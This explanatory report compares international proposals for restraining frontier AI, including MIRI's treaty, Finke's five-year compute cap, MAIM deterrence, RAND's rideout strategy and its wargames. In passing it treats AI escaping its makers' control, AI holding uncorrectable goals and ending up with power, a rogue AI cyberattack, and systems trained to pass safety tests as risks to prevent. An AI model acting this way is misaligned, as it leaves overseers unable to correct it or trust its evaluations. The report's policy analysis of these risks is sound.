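*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides the full text of a treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty would implement the kind of halt that Barnett and Scher favour. It would ban building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

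The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴, and anyone who wanted to use more than 10²² would have to get approval and accept monitoring. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, a separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, the further training a model receives after the main run. These limits are well below what the largest models have used. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not train new ones with as many operations as GPT-4.

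Chips are easier to control than software because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under the treaty, owners would have to place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect home computers. The deadlines for registering clusters roughly match the time each would need to complete a forbidden training run:

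| Size of cluster (in H100 chips) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters could exceed the limit within hours, so inspectors would have to be on site the day the treaty took effect. These clusters are also the easiest to find, because they need large buildings and as much electricity as a small city.

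The treaty's most contentious articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a limit on training would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, five years from now 16 chips could do what currently takes 16 × 3⁵, or about 3,900. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore ban work on much more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, while allowing narrow systems such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

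Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues reply that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers, including by offering asylum. These measures might expose a large secret programme, since many people would know about it, but they would probably miss a small group with a good idea. Such a group is most dangerous when its idea greatly reduces the number of chips needed.

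### Who would run the halt, and who could end it

Any state could join the treaty, but an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern it by unanimous agreement. Amendments would take effect when the council agreed on them, and other members could only make recommendations. This would make quick changes easier but give the two leaders the kind of control over the rules that followers fear. More states could join the council later if both leaders agreed.

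Short-notice inspections would also need the council's unanimous approval, which appears to let either leader block an inspection of itself. The treaty partly offsets this by having each leader do its own verification, using its intelligence agencies and everything the treaty's technical body learns. A government that blocked an inspection would therefore arouse suspicion, and its secret might still get out.

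Members would respond to a violation with measures such as sanctions or a demand that the violator give up chips. As a last resort, the treaty would allow members to use cyber operations or military force against an attempt to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. Members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. If that country had nuclear weapons, attacking it could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

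The timetable for disputes would also be tight. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. An accused state has five days to explain itself, then another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council orders an inspection. Six of the 12 days could therefore pass before inspectors entered the building, even if the council decided at once. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give everyone much more warning, perhaps a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and governments' willingness to act.

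The treaty has no end date but provides for a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified by years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. A member could leave with twelve months' notice but would first have to hand over its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable, so leaving would not enable it to resume training.

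The strongest objection to the halt is that it could become a tool of oppression, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might control it. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is distant, governments would acquire these powers long before they needed them. Either leader could also keep the halt in force by refusing to amend it, even after the danger had passed.

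The treaty leaves open who should profit from AI, how countries may use existing systems and who would eventually run the global project, but it already settles much of what a full agreement would.

### Reaching the treaty by stages

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly provides it. Some policies do gain support this way, but supporters of policies that are never adopted make the same argument. The plan for reaching the treaty in stages is a better answer, because its early steps would be useful even if the later ones were never taken.

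In the first stage, the two governments would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips within their own borders. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, confidentially brief each other every year on their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them only after these steps. The treaty would follow, then research on how to build superintelligence safely, and finally its construction.

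Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path, not a recommendation. It resembles the inspectors' gradual progress from counting chips to examining training runs, and governments could stop at any stage. The difficulty is that it takes time. If algorithms improve threefold each year and the governments spend four years on the early stages, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would by then allow training that now takes 81 times as many. The governments would therefore have to agree to a much lower limit than the one in the draft, and rivals would meanwhile have built more chips and perhaps hidden some.

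### A five-year limit with a way out

Finke proposes an agreement that would expire unless its members agreed on how to continue. For five years, it would cap the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would draw up relaxation conditions, which loosen the agreement's restrictions once met, in this case by raising the cap. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases and reserves the term "termination condition" for a condition that ends the agreement.

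The members, whom Finke takes to be China and the NATO countries, would have to approve the conditions for lifting the cap. If they could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or let it end. A member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The agreement would leave open how to divide the benefits, almost everything about how countries use AI and, at first, the conditions for lifting the cap.

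This last feature lets countries sign before they agree on what "safe enough" means. Finke borrows from the 1985 ozone convention the idea of studying first and deciding later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would apply the restriction from the start and postpone only the conditions for loosening it.

The new organisation would have a difficult job because its conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society, and because a condition can look satisfied when it isn't. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the condition had required the system to pass only the first test, governments would have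 raised the cap in reliance on a defence that soon failed.

Two other conditions for raising the cap would be easy to manipulate. If the cap could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep it in place could cause an incident. If it could rise only once a joint global project existed, any state whose membership was essential could demand major concessions for joining. An expert council could weigh several kinds of evidence together, but governments might not accept its judgement, because it would be deciding how much risk they should take.

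Finke chose the four-month notice period by imagining a country outside the agreement that has just bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members that gave notice immediately could resume larger training runs before that country caught up. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under MIRI's draft, the country would instead face pressure to join and possibly an attack on its project.

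The two proposals also favor opposite sides when members disagree. In MIRI's treaty, the restrictions stay unless both leaders agree to change them, so the more cautious leader can keep them in place. Under Finke's agreement, the restrictions lapse unless the members agree to continue, so the member most eager to resume can end them by refusing every condition. Finke expects the need for joint approval to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict, but this works only if the members who want faster progress also have something to lose when the agreement expires.

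Unanimous acceptance also becomes less likely as the number of members grows. If China and the 32 NATO countries each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposed set of conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept would be only 18% (0.95³³). Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group whose consent is enough. If that group were the United States and China, the chance would be about 90%, but the other 31 countries would have to trust them.

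The most serious weakness is that the cap would not stop AI from improving, as Finke readily accepts. If the computing needed for a given result fell to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers working at the cap would need only 1/243 as much after five years and about 1/2,200 as much after seven. If the first dangerous system is close, it could arrive before the organisation had finished its report. The members could compensate by lowering the cap, but to hold capability constant they would have to cut it to a third of its previous level every year, and it would be much harder to win support for that agreement.

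Finke's agreement asks for less than a halt, so it has a better chance of attracting signatures. It would also give researchers some years to find out how safety work progresses under a cap. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That makes the proposal more realistic about today's politics than MIRI's, but it also leaves a government that expects a decisive advantage from cheating with little reason to comply.

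### A month at a time

In his Forethought post, MacAskill proposes that whichever country leads in AI start by pausing frontier development for a month as AI progress begins to accelerate sharply. Its leaders could then decide to pause for another month, and later for several more. The pause binds only the country that declares it and leaves later decisions open. MacAskill thinks this is much easier to achieve than a ban lasting decades, and that leaders would make each decision with better information and help from more advanced AI.

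He would apply the same method to the larger political questions. Once somebody had built AI that was as capable as a human and did what people intended, the leading country would host the one-month constitutional convention described earlier. A temporary constitution would be in force during any extension, and the process might last months or, if people insisted on working through every question themselves, thousands of years.

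Repeated short extensions are fragile, however. Suppose that leaders have a 90% chance of renewing the pause at each decision. If they renew it one month at a time, a 16-month pause requires 15 renewals and has about a 21% chance of lasting. If the periods instead last one, one, two, four and eight months, it requires only four renewals and has a 66% chance. Lengthening the periods as confidence grows would therefore make the pause much more likely to last, although a mistaken decision could also do harm for longer.

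The leader's rivals are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A country that paused alone would therefore have about half a year to negotiate an agreement before falling behind, so a pause could not replace an agreement for long. MacAskill claims only that the leader could pause for one month and stay ahead, and on these estimates he is right.

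The convention has a different limitation. It would meet only after someone had built human-level AI and made it safe, so it would do nothing about the dangers of building that AI. It would also depend on the host being willing to share power when it might have the least need to. One reply is that a leader worried about sabotage or war could gain safety from a settlement that others accepted. The delegates would still know who controlled the most capable AI. The temporary constitution would also need a reliable way to expire, since MacAskill himself warns that a minimal set of norms can lead to lock-in.

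### Companies that set their own pace

"We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with the companies. According to the news agency ANI, its three steps were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

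The evaluators would mainly contribute information, since a state cannot promise much about AI it does not understand. By working inside companies, they would also learn how outsiders can examine a model without leaking its secrets, which governments would need to know before agreeing to inspections.

But an evaluator who finds a danger may have no power to stop the work, and a company can withdraw its promise. Coordination on the pace of development would have to include any company able to catch up, as well as companies in China. Finke recounts that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

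Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was less sympathetic. He told CNBC in September that the companies "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Each company can slow down by itself, but as in the earlier example of a government deciding whether to wait a year, caution on one side does not make a rival less likely to rush. Amodei's plan addresses this problem only if the companies reach the stage of coordinating, and for that they would probably need governments to permit the arrangement and extend it to companies that refused.

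### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage deters states from bidding for dominance, without the need for a signed agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to remain competitive. MAIM restrains a state only as far as others can threaten it, and it does not settle any question about benefits, permitted uses or long-term limits.

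*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM soon after the MAIM proposal appeared. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND repeats and extends those criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so is not believable. Even with good intelligence, neither would know when the other had come close enough to superintelligence to justify starting a war. A state that expected superintelligence to keep it safe from attack would also have a reason to hurry.

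The lack of a clear threshold could make mistakes likely over time. Suppose two governments each review the other's progress every month, and at each review the reviewing government has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it must attack. Over five years the two would conduct 120 reviews, and the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. The 1% is invented, but even a 0.2% chance per review would give a 21% chance over the five years.

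Supporters of MAIM can answer that it is partly a prediction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, and governments would be safer discussing it openly. This is a reasonable argument for studying the threat but a weaker one for relying on it, because governments that recognised the danger could instead promise not to attack and agree on what they would tell each other.

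*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models this choice as a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if they play only once, both choose sabotage. Repeated play can make cooperation the better choice. In an example with invented numbers, each country gains 5 a year if neither sabotages the other and 2 a year if both do. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gains 6 that year, but both then sabotage each other forever. Peace is therefore better for a country that values next year's gains at least 25% as much as this year's. A country that expects a breakthrough to decide the outcome this year has no future cooperation to lose, so sabotage is the better choice.

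Whether MAIM is needed therefore depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with some fields well ahead of others, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If one breakthrough does bring overwhelming power, his objection that there is no obvious moment to attack is much weaker, although the other objections remain.

### Riding it out

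Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI research and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards because it depends on a standing readiness to strike, while nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which took away the reason to strike first.

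*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, gives resilience an even larger role. Its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) calls for making the systems on which American AI depends harder to disrupt and for developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or limit its pace.

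Rideout prohibits nothing and binds only the government that adopts it. It does not require trust, inspectors or an end date. It could also make later agreements easier to reach. In the earlier example of a rising state and a declining one, the declining state kept the peace if its rival's future chance of winning a war was about 57% instead of 70%. The rising state could lower its chance to that level by sharing chips or technology, but the declining state might achieve the same by improving its own defences.

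Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, AI may for a time be able to exploit weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired. Resilience would also do little against a superintelligent system that had escaped its makers' control, which is the danger MIRI most wants to prevent. One reply is that, if AI progresses gradually, each smaller incident would teach people how to deal with the next. This is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for engineered pandemics, since the first one could be the worst.

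Resilience measures can also make verification harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of AI infrastructure to protect it from attack. MIRI's treaty would require countries to declare their chips and move them to a few monitored sites, and Scher and colleagues advise governments not to build secret data centres in the meantime. A country that spent five years hiding its chips would be less vulnerable to sabotage, but its rivals would find it much harder to believe any later declaration of how many it had. A government that wants both resilience and the option of a verifiable treaty could concentrate on measures that would not hinder inspections, such as stronger computer security, better disease detection and backup power.

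### What the United States and China have agreed

Existing arrangements are much more modest. The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the delegations compared their views of the risks and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Later that year, the two countries' leaders affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat this as a foundation for the first stage of their plan.

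In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cited the White House fact sheet in reporting that the dialogue would next meet by November. The United States called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune.

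Neither government had promised to limit what it or its companies build. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides still needed to agree on the leading dangers, and he mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and non-state attackers. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange good practices with China for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Less than a week later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China protested.

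Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which describes a general appeal from Xi for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, rather than an agreement about military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this is weak evidence of a new commitment without a text that both governments have endorsed.

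The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear from the reports of the summit whether officials also held the meeting of the new dialogue that the White House had promised by November. A broader agreement did not look close either, since Trump said on the day of the summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

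If Bessent's account is right, the military principle is an interim coexistence norm under which both governments avoid a particular kind of conduct but otherwise remain rivals in AI. But "involved" and "major" are undefined. The officer with four minutes to accept or reject an AI system's advice to launch missiles is involved in the decision, and two governments could disagree about whether that is enough. Nobody has announced a way to check compliance, an end date or a procedure for settling such a dispute.

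The channel could be useful during a crisis, although critics can fairly say that it restrains nobody and lets both governments appear responsible while they keep racing. In the calculation about monthly reviews, if a call to the other side corrected four out of five mistaken decisions to attack, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over five years would fall from about 70% to 21%. But the official making the call would have to believe the answer, and governments that have never exchanged information about their data centres or large training runs would have little to check it against.

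The two countries have part of MIRI's first stage in place and the beginnings of its second. They have a statement about nuclear weapons, a reported principle about military AI and a promised channel, but no announced system of yearly disclosures or advance notice of training runs. They could add both without agreeing on a limit. Their leaders can next discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

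## How the proposals are assessed

A government with limited time and political capital needs a way to compare a communication channel, a cap on computing power and a worldwide halt. Writers on AI governance use different criteria, partly because they are judging different things. Finke grades the conditions for loosening a limit on AI, Barnett and Scher grade whole strategies, and researchers at RAND ask how much control over the future a strategy leaves to people. Nearly all these assessments are expert judgements, not measurements.

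### Conditions for loosening a limit

Finke judges a relaxation condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the condition holds only when the risks of further AI development have really fallen.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that it holds, from evidence that every signatory trusts.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether each state keeps enough control over its own affairs, including a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
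- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke grades seven kinds of condition as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for loosening the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
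| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" includes both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects, such as cyberattacks and unemployment.

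Accuracy and verifiability conflict because the things governments most want to know are the hardest to observe. One of Finke's examples is a council of experts that estimates the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Its estimates would address nearly the right question, but nobody could check them. At the other extreme, the agreement could require each government to submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI. Anyone could check that the plans had been submitted, but this would not show whether they would work.

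A mathematical proof that an AI system cannot produce certain outputs may not fully satisfy both criteria. Other experts could check the proof, but it would cover only the dangers that somebody has defined precisely. Finke also notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as unattainable.

The cap involves the same trade-off. Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and Finke would in principle prefer to restrict particular abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help. Inspectors can count chips, but there is no definition of such an ability that a determined developer could not get around.

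A test can become less accurate once money depends on passing it. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition, whatever its purpose. Suppose half of submitted systems are safe, and a test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. About 90% of the systems that pass are then safe. If developers learn to train for the test until 60% of unsafe systems pass, that share falls to about 61%, even though it is still just as easy to see which systems have passed.

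Some of Finke's grades are questionable. A database Finke cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, about one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A condition that allowed no incidents would therefore never be satisfied. The parties would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to count and whether the AI system or its user was to blame, so a grade of "high" for verifiability looks generous. Finke's table also grades having no relaxation condition as "medium" for precedent, but the accompanying text calls its precedent low.

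### How the ranking changes the answer

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke does not turn the grades into scores, but a rough calculation shows how much this order matters. It counts low, medium and high grades as 1, 2 and 3, and weights the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, ahead of an absence of incidents with 21 and a fixed end date with 19. With equal weights, the fixed end date comes first. With the weights reversed, it leads by a wide margin with 26, and preparedness ties for last with 17.

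The ranking depends on how dangerous governments believe AI is. Finke assumes they would fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and Finke thinks this kind of fear led states to accept nuclear inspections they might otherwise have rejected. Finke argues that governments willing to negotiate a limit on AI would probably be similarly afraid. This is plausible, but it means the ranking suits governments that are already convinced of the danger. More sceptical governments would give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

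A stronger belief in AI's benefits makes accuracy more important, because more is lost if a limit stays in force after AI has become safe.

The table cannot show whether Finke's own recommendation is a good one. Finke would have a new organisation write the relaxation conditions during a five-year limit, and nobody can grade those conditions for accuracy until they are written. Governments would therefore sign without knowing how the agreement would do on accuracy, the criterion Finke considers most important, though they would know when it would end.

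### Four outcomes to avoid

Barnett and Scher compare strategies by the risk of four catastrophic outcomes: loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of a harmful order. Besides a halt and mutual threats of sabotage, they consider a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and a Light-Touch approach that leaves most decisions to companies.

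| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The National Project does badly because it involves racing to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control, while rivals have strong reasons to interfere. MIRI adds in its plain-language summary that even an American victory would not last, because the AI systems would end up with the power. This argument depends on the systems having goals of their own that their makers cannot correct. Someone more optimistic about controlling AI would rate the project's risk of losing control lower, but might still worry about war and lock-in.

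Threat of Sabotage gets a low grade for misuse because, as Barnett and Scher note, AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A company that improved its security to keep out criminals might also shut out the foreign spies that deterrence relies on.

A halt has the lowest or joint-lowest risk in every column, so giving more weight to one of the four outcomes could never make another strategy rank above it. A critic has to dispute the grades or point to something the columns leave out. The most obvious omission is the chance that governments will try to arrange a halt and fail. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but the risk grades do not include it.

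Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% under a working halt, 30% under mutual threats of sabotage, and 50% if governments spend years pursuing a halt without success. Pursuing a halt is then better than relying on threats of sabotage only if it has more than a 44% chance of succeeding. Building the off switch first would make failure less dangerous, since the monitoring would still be useful.

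The grade for lock-in depends on how a halt comes about, so two halts with the same rules could deserve different grades. MIRI considers the risk relatively low if countries jointly build the means to stop AI, and more severe if one country imposes a halt after gaining a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including how likely a sabotage regime is and how well governments could monitor one another's computing power. The answers could change several grades in the table.

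### Keeping agency and options

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026), starts from two things people would need to benefit from AI: a way for humans and AI to coexist in which humans retain meaningful agency, and enough stability among competing powers to make that possible. Yuan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, calls this approach "agency and optionality" in an introduction to a Chinese translation of the paper. Yuan highlights the paper's claim that the American and Chinese governments both have reason to avoid a future in which they can no longer decide their own course.

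This test can reject a strategy that prevents extinction, such as permanently handing all major decisions to an AI system to avoid a war. The test applies the idea of option value to politics, as does Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy.

The difficulty in applying the test is deciding whose agency counts. A strong state may keep its own freedom of action by limiting everyone else's, and a government can preserve its self-determination while its citizens have little say. A halt would take choices away from AI companies and researchers today so that people have more choices later. The US and Chinese governments might both endorse the test because each has its own freedom in mind. The test gives them a shared reason to rule out permanent loss of control, but it is much less helpful for deciding how many chips each may have.

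### What players recommended in a simulated crisis

RAND has also studied how people might choose in an emergency. In its Infinite Potential exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours responding to an imagined AI crisis, usually as members of the US National Security Council. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, who together spent more than 1,400 hours in the sessions.

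*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had one official among twelve players.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, which bears most directly on whether rivals will agree to restrain themselves. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the US government for direct support. The players must advise the president.

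The players' advice depended largely on two beliefs. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures and favoured more aggressive action, even if it made the relationship with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

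Players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage and whether technical claims by a company or a rival were true. In the game, a false claim could push the government towards a race as effectively as a true one. This is an argument for giving officials independent access to AI systems before a crisis, whatever agreement they hope to sign.

A later exercise about AI-designed viruses, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. The advice its 119 participants gave over ten sessions depended on questions such as whether AI was only a "force multiplier" for biological weapons or a "game changer". In a separate RAND model, the decision to race likewise depends on how the perceived advantage of moving first compares with the perceived danger. But the model assumes this trade-off, so its agreement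 with the exercises does little to confirm their results.

### What the games can tell negotiators

Games are good at revealing what people will need to know and which decisions they have not prepared for. Girven describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues use them because the important factors in an AGI crisis are still uncertain. A player who suddenly has to decide whether to believe a company's claim may notice a gap in the government's plans that nobody noticed when reading them.

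The games cannot show how often real governments would choose restraint. RAND did not choose the players at random. Players in the same room also influence one another, so each session is closer to one observation than to a dozen. Even if RAND had chosen the six Two Moonshots groups at random and all six had given the same advice, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that would give that advice would run from 54% to 100%.

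In Two Moonshots, the players all advise an American president, and China's decision is scripted. No Chinese team can respond to an offer of talks, reveal that the intelligence was wrong or break a promise. The exercise therefore provides some evidence about whether Americans might propose an agreement, but almost none about whether China would accept or keep it.

It is also unclear how much the players' beliefs influenced their advice. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely to believe that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. To test this, researchers could give some groups an assessment that the advantage would last and others one that it would fade within months, then compare their recommendations.

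### A channel and a compute limit side by side

These approaches overlap enough to suggest seven questions a government could ask about any interim arrangement. The table applies them to the incident channel the United States and China announced in September 2026 and to a five-year training limit like Finke's.

| Question | Incident channel | Five-year compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| How much irreversible risk does it remove? | Some risk of war by mistake | Some risk from dangerous new systems, but less as algorithms improve |
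| Which capable actors does it cover? | Two governments | China, the NATO countries and their companies |
| Would others see a breach in time? | Often not, because silence may mean there was no incident | Probably for large data centres, but not for better methods |
| Who gains bargaining power? | Hardly anyone | It depends on why the leader is ahead |
| How does it end? | No announced date, and either side can stop answering | After five years, unless the parties agree to continue |
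| What benefits are forgone? | Almost none | Possibly large ones |
| Could enforcement cause war or entrench a government? | Very unlikely, as there is nothing to enforce | Unlikely if only reputations are at stake, but more likely if members use force |

The limit looks better at reducing risk, but only if new AI systems are the larger danger. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic war by mistake is 1%, and the chance of catastrophe from a newly trained system is 4%. A channel that halved the risk of war would remove half a percentage point, while a limit that cut the risk from new systems by a quarter would remove a full point. If the risk from new systems were only 1%, the limit would remove a quarter of a point, less than the channel.

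Robot Insurgency helps explain why a channel might matter. In that scenario, a cyberattack on drones, vehicles and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith and colleagues report that players considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which might require the United States to act first in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI system was responsible, players wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks, but they did not think the government could pursue both responses.

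A call to Beijing could help if Chinese officials could show that the same attack had hit their own systems. But a guilty government would deny responsibility too, so players wanted the United States to be able to trace attacks itself. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The limit could either weaken or strengthen the leader's bargaining power. If the leader is ahead because it can afford larger training runs, a common limit removes much of its advantage. If it is ahead because of better methods, the limit leaves that advantage in place and stops the follower from making up for it with more chips. The two governments might have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to find out which is true.

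The benefits forgone under the limit are easier to illustrate. If new AI systems would otherwise add 1% a year to a country's income, and the limit halved that, income after five years would be about 2.5% lower than without it. A government that fears an imminent catastrophe would readily accept this loss. One that mainly fears an accidental war might prefer the channel, which costs very little.

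Neither arrangement is better on every question, and a change that improves an arrangement on one question can make it worse on another. If the countries that joined the limit agreed to use force against cheaters, they would deter some cheating but make war more likely. Admitting more countries would cover more of the danger but might give more governments a veto over the conditions for relaxing the limit. Removing the end date would stop companies from preparing for it but make it easier for whoever ran the agreement to entrench themselves.

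The limit and the channel can also work together, since a government that suspected a breach could use the channel to ask for an explanation before retaliating.

### How far to trust the grades

The main weakness of all these assessments is that a few authors assigned the grades, and nobody can yet check them against results because no international limit on frontier training has ever been in force. The grades also depend on assumptions that could quickly become outdated.

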